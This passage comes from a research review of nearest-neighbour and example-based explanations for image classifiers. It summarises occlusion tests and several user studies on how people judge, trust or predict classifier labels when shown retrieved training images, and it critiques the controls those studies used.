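The other version divides images into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and also works for networks without convolutional layers. It covers everything outside a patch, enlarges the patch to fill the network's input, and compares the resulting penultimate-layer activations. It takes about 60 seconds for ten neighbours, compared with about 2 seconds for the grid.

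In one example from Kenny and colleagues, a network labels a zebra as a fence. The method matches blue background and grassy fields in the photograph to similar areas in training images of fences. They take these areas to be where the network learned the features behind the mistake. The search shows only that the matched areas have similar features and are important according to the activation map or patch scores.

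Kenny and colleagues tested the two halves of this explanation separately. For the query, they covered the selected region, or everything except that region, and measured how much the predicted class's logit changed. This tests the original network without retraining. All their methods for choosing regions did better than random choice overall, but covering small regions of ImageNet photographs worked poorly, and the superpixel methods did worse than random there. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the outline of the covered patch still revealed the object's shape.

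For the training images, they covered the regions that the method treats as important, fine-tuned the network on the altered images for 2,500 steps, and measured its accuracy on the test set. When they covered every superpixel with a positive importance score, accuracy was:

| Dataset | Important regions hidden | Random regions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (200 kinds of bird) | 45.86% | 61.55% |
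| ImageNet | 65.68% | 68.41% |

The difference is 15.7 percentage points for the birds but only 2.7 for ImageNet, where the method covered about two thirds of each image on average. In a check with the training images completely covered, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so fine-tuning had continued long enough for the network to lose what it had learned before.

This is good evidence that the network needs information in the selected regions to classify birds. It is weaker evidence about any particular explanation, because the experiment covered up regions throughout the training set and measured average accuracy. It did not test whether covering up the matching region in one query's neighbours changed the prediction for that query.

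Kenny and colleagues advise some caution because the results come from retrained networks. When the usual features are hidden, a network can learn to rely on others, so the drop in accuracy may understate how much the original network used the hidden regions. The drop could also overstate it, because the network trains on images with holes in them and then classifies complete ones. The random regions partly control for this, but holes that follow an object's outline may disrupt training differently from scattered holes.

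The zebra could provide a more specific test. A researcher could cover the grass and blue background in the training images of fences, retrain with several seeds, and count how often the new networks label the zebra as a fence. As a control, the researcher could cover areas of the same size elsewhere in those images. If the error became much rarer only when the matching backgrounds were covered, that would be good evidence that the network had learned the mistake from them. Covering the background in only the image shown to the user would probably change little, because the network would still learn the same association from the other fence images.

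## What people take from the examples

None of the tests described so far involves a person looking at the retrieved pictures. Researchers have also shown the pictures to people and measured whether people like them, whether the pictures make a label look more correct, and whether they help people judge the classifier.

### Which explanation people prefer

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, collected 4,970 responses from 455 people in four online studies, on images, text, sound and heart recordings. Each question in the image study showed a CIFAR-10 picture, the network's label and two explanations, and the participant picked the better explanation. One of the six methods showed the training images most similar to the picture, measured by cosine similarity in the last convolutional layer. Participants chose this method in 89.6% of the comparisons that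 included it, and chose the runner-up, a heat map called Grad-CAM++, in 50.8% of the comparisons that included it.

Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest why people preferred example images to heat maps. When a network labels a picture as an aeroplane, a heat map may mark the sky, but people expect it to mark the plane. The researchers see some irony in heat maps becoming less popular because they show what the network relies on. If the network does rely on the sky, the heat map helps people notice a problem that a picture of another plane would hide.

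The participants' preference therefore doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to the network. They saw only the finished explanations and couldn't check them against the network. If a search that didn't use the network had found equally good-looking planes, participants would presumably have preferred them just as often.

### Mistakes that look less wrong

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested COLE's neighbours in two experiments, with 165 and 184 people. Participants saw a handwritten digit with the network's label and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct. One group also saw the three nearest training images, while the control group saw three unrelated digits with their labels.

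The neighbours did not significantly change the ratings of correct labels. For misclassified digits, they raised the average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. These are modest effects, of about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, and people still clearly rejected the labels. The neighbours did not significantly affect trust in the system, which depended much more on how many errors people saw. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, also found that neighbours change how correct a misclassification seems to people.

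This change could be a gain in understanding, since zeros in the training set that look like a 6 do make the mistake more reasonable. But similar zeros from a pixel search might have had the same effect. The control group's digits were unrelated to the query, so the experiments can't separate the network's contribution from the effect of seeing similar digits. The first group also read in the instructions that the program had learned from digits labelled by people, which may have affected the ratings.

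In later work on matching parts of images, Kenny and colleagues tested whether drawing boxes around those parts adds to this effect. Their 163 participants saw 24 misclassified ImageNet photographs, each with a neighbour, along with eight correctly classified ones. The misclassified photographs were divided into two sets, and each person saw one set with boxes and the other without.

The main result is an average rating of 1.93 against 1.77. As Kenny and colleagues describe it, this compares set B with boxes to set A with boxes, so only the photographs differ. People also rated set B higher in general. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the boxes.

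A later analysis compared the same four ambiguous photographs from set B with and without boxes. One showed a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". The photographs' average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The p-value was 0.036 in a one-tailed test, or about 0.07 in a two-tailed test, and Kenny and colleagues chose these photographs after seeing how people rated them. I would treat this as a reason to run another experiment, not as an established effect. Boxes around the lemons might also make the label seem more reasonable by drawing attention to the lemons, even if the network didn't use them.

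### Telling right labels from wrong ones

Ratings of correctness don't show whether people have become better judges. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special expertise to decide whether a ResNet-34 network's labels were right. Each person judged 30 images, either from ImageNet or from Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw an explanation:

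| Explanation shown | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The neighbours came from the predicted class, and the search used the last convolutional layer. On ImageNet, people who saw the neighbours did significantly better than people who saw either heat map in the table. Before each question, every participant had seen three random training images of the predicted class, so the benefit probably didn't come just from seeing examples of the class.

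On dogs, people did significantly worse with neighbours than with no explanation, probably because someone who doesn't know the breeds will find a similar-looking dog convincing even when the label is wrong. The network had misclassified two thirds of the images in the pool, many of them altered to fool it. If each person's questions had the same mix, someone who called every label wrong would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

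The heat map in the third row of the table is a useful control because it came from a program that marks whatever object stands out in a picture, without using the classifier. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues didn't include a similar control for the neighbours.

Showing neighbours from only the predicted class also leaves out the other likely classes. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Probable-Class Nearest-Neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, show neighbours from several of the classes the network ranks as most likely. *PCNN* (2023), an earlier version, describes the experiment on birds. The researchers chose 600 photographs, half of them misclassified, and each person accepted or rejected the predicted label for 30 of them. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted species, while the other saw one from each of five likely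 species. They report that people were more accurate with the probable-class neighbours, on both birds and dogs.

These neighbours affect the system's decision, because a second network compares them with the query and its similarity scores adjust the classifier's confidence in each class. But people may have done better simply because they could see the rival species, in which case one random photograph of each might have helped as much.

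*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* had already tested neighbours on digits in Kannada, an Indian script, which most participants couldn't read. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* describes a follow-up with 98 people and 36 digits, half of them misclassified. One group saw three neighbours chosen by COLE and the other saw three chosen by the feature-guided method:

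| Measure | COLE | Feature-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the label | 65% | 70% |
| Average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Trust in the system and the perceived helpfulness of the examples did not differ significantly. The feature-guided images were farther from the query than COLE's but closer to the typical digit of the predicted class, as expected, since the formula leaves out the query. People who can't read Kannada need to know what a normal 4 looks like, and the feature-guided images show them. In this experiment, the feature-guided images helped people more, even though they give less information about how the network treated the query.

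In all these tasks, the correct answer depends on what the photograph shows, such as whether the bird is a lorikeet. Someone with a good field guide could get every answer right without learning anything about the network, so better accuracy doesn't show that people learned from the neighbours how the network works.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) used a task that does depend on the classifier. In it, 149 people predicted whether the classifier would label a picture as related to baseball. They worked through three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each picture. From the second block on, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours.

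In the last block, this group predicted 14.3 answers correctly on average, compared with 12.8 for the control group. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block, so anyone who assumed it would always be right could have scored about 14. The neighbours tended to help when most of them belonged to the class the classifier chose, and to hurt otherwise. This suggests that people based their predictions partly on what the neighbours showed.

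A fixed network, already trained on ImageNet, produced the features, and a separate set of decision trees learned to classify the baseball pictures from them. The search for neighbours used only the features, compressed to two dimensions, so it didn't depend on what the trees had learned. Replacing them with random trees would have left every neighbour the same, just as randomising a network's final layer doesn't change the neighbours found from its penultimate activations.

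The neighbours also affected how accurately people identified the pictures. The neighbour group correctly judged whether a picture showed baseball 98.9% of the time in the first block but 93.4% in the last, while the control group stayed at about 98%.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could detect a fault that the researchers had planted. The researchers trained some networks normally and others to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class linked to that signal. Then 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw training images ranked by influence functions.

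Participants who didn't know about the possible signals couldn't use any of the explanations to detect the fault. Among those who did know, only a method that tests for named concepts seemed to help, and only when the signal was visible. The training images may not have shown the difference between the networks, since influence functions can be biased towards a few images with large norms. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing such methods on a query that contains the suspected signal, but a user can do this only if they already suspect a signal.

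### Neighbours from another source

To test whether people benefit from neighbours chosen by the network's own measure of similarity, researchers have to give some participants neighbours chosen another way. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) came closest to this. Participants classified pictures as butterflies or moths, or chest X-rays as normal or showing pneumonia. With each picture, they saw one training image from each class but no network's prediction.

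The training images were chosen in three ways: using an ordinary classifier's features, using a network that had also learned from people's judgements of which pictures look alike, and at random within each class.

| Source of the images | Accuracy on butterflies and moths | Accuracy on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Network also trained on people's judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
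| Random choice within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |

The ordinary classifier was 97.5% accurate on butterflies and moths, but people did worse with its neighbours than with random examples. On X-rays, its neighbours and the random examples gave similar results. Two pictures can match on the classifier's features while looking quite different to a person, so neighbours that accurately show which images the classifier treats as similar can still mislead someone looking for a visual match.

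People's similarity judgements did little to predict this. When 30 participants compared the two networks' neighbours from the picture's own class, they judged the second network's to be more similar to the picture only 53% of the time. The classification task also used neighbours from the other class, so this comparison covers only half of what people saw in that task.

Liu and colleagues warn against pairing an ordinary classifier with examples from a separate network that matches human perception. Because that network didn't make the prediction, they argue, its examples would persuade people without justifying the label. They instead trained one network both to classify and to match human perception, so its neighbours come from the features it uses to classify.

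Their experiment shows that the source of the neighbours can matter a great deal to people, but it doesn't show whether people learn anything about the classifier. Participants labelled the pictures themselves, and the second network differed from the first in more than its random seed, because it had been trained on human judgements.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) includes a placebo control for written explanations. The task was to judge the size of a model's error. Accuracy was 47.9% with an explanation written for the case, 45.8% with one written for a different case, and 45.0% with none. The differences were not significant, but the real explanations raised confidence.

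No published study seems to have run the equivalent test on retrieved images. In such a test, every group would judge the same classifier, with the same labels and test images, but each would see neighbours found using a different source, which could be the classifier's own features, pixels, a copy of the network with random weights or another ordinary trained network. All the neighbours should come from the predicted class, so that the groups don't differ in how often the neighbours' class matches the prediction.

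Such a study would need more participants than most of the studies described here. Given the spread of scores in Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet study, it would need about 60 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the neighbours' full advantage of 3.6 percentage points over no explanation. If pixel neighbours gave half that advantage, detecting the difference between them and the classifier's own neighbours would take about 240 people per group.

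The task would also have to depend on the classifier. For example, participants could try to identify which of two networks relies on a planted coloured dot. If they did equally well with neighbours from an unrelated source, they would have learned nothing extra about the classifier from its own neighbours. If they did better with its own neighbours, the researcher would still need to check that those images weren't just closer visual matches. One way is to have other people rate the similarity and then compare sets with equal ratings.
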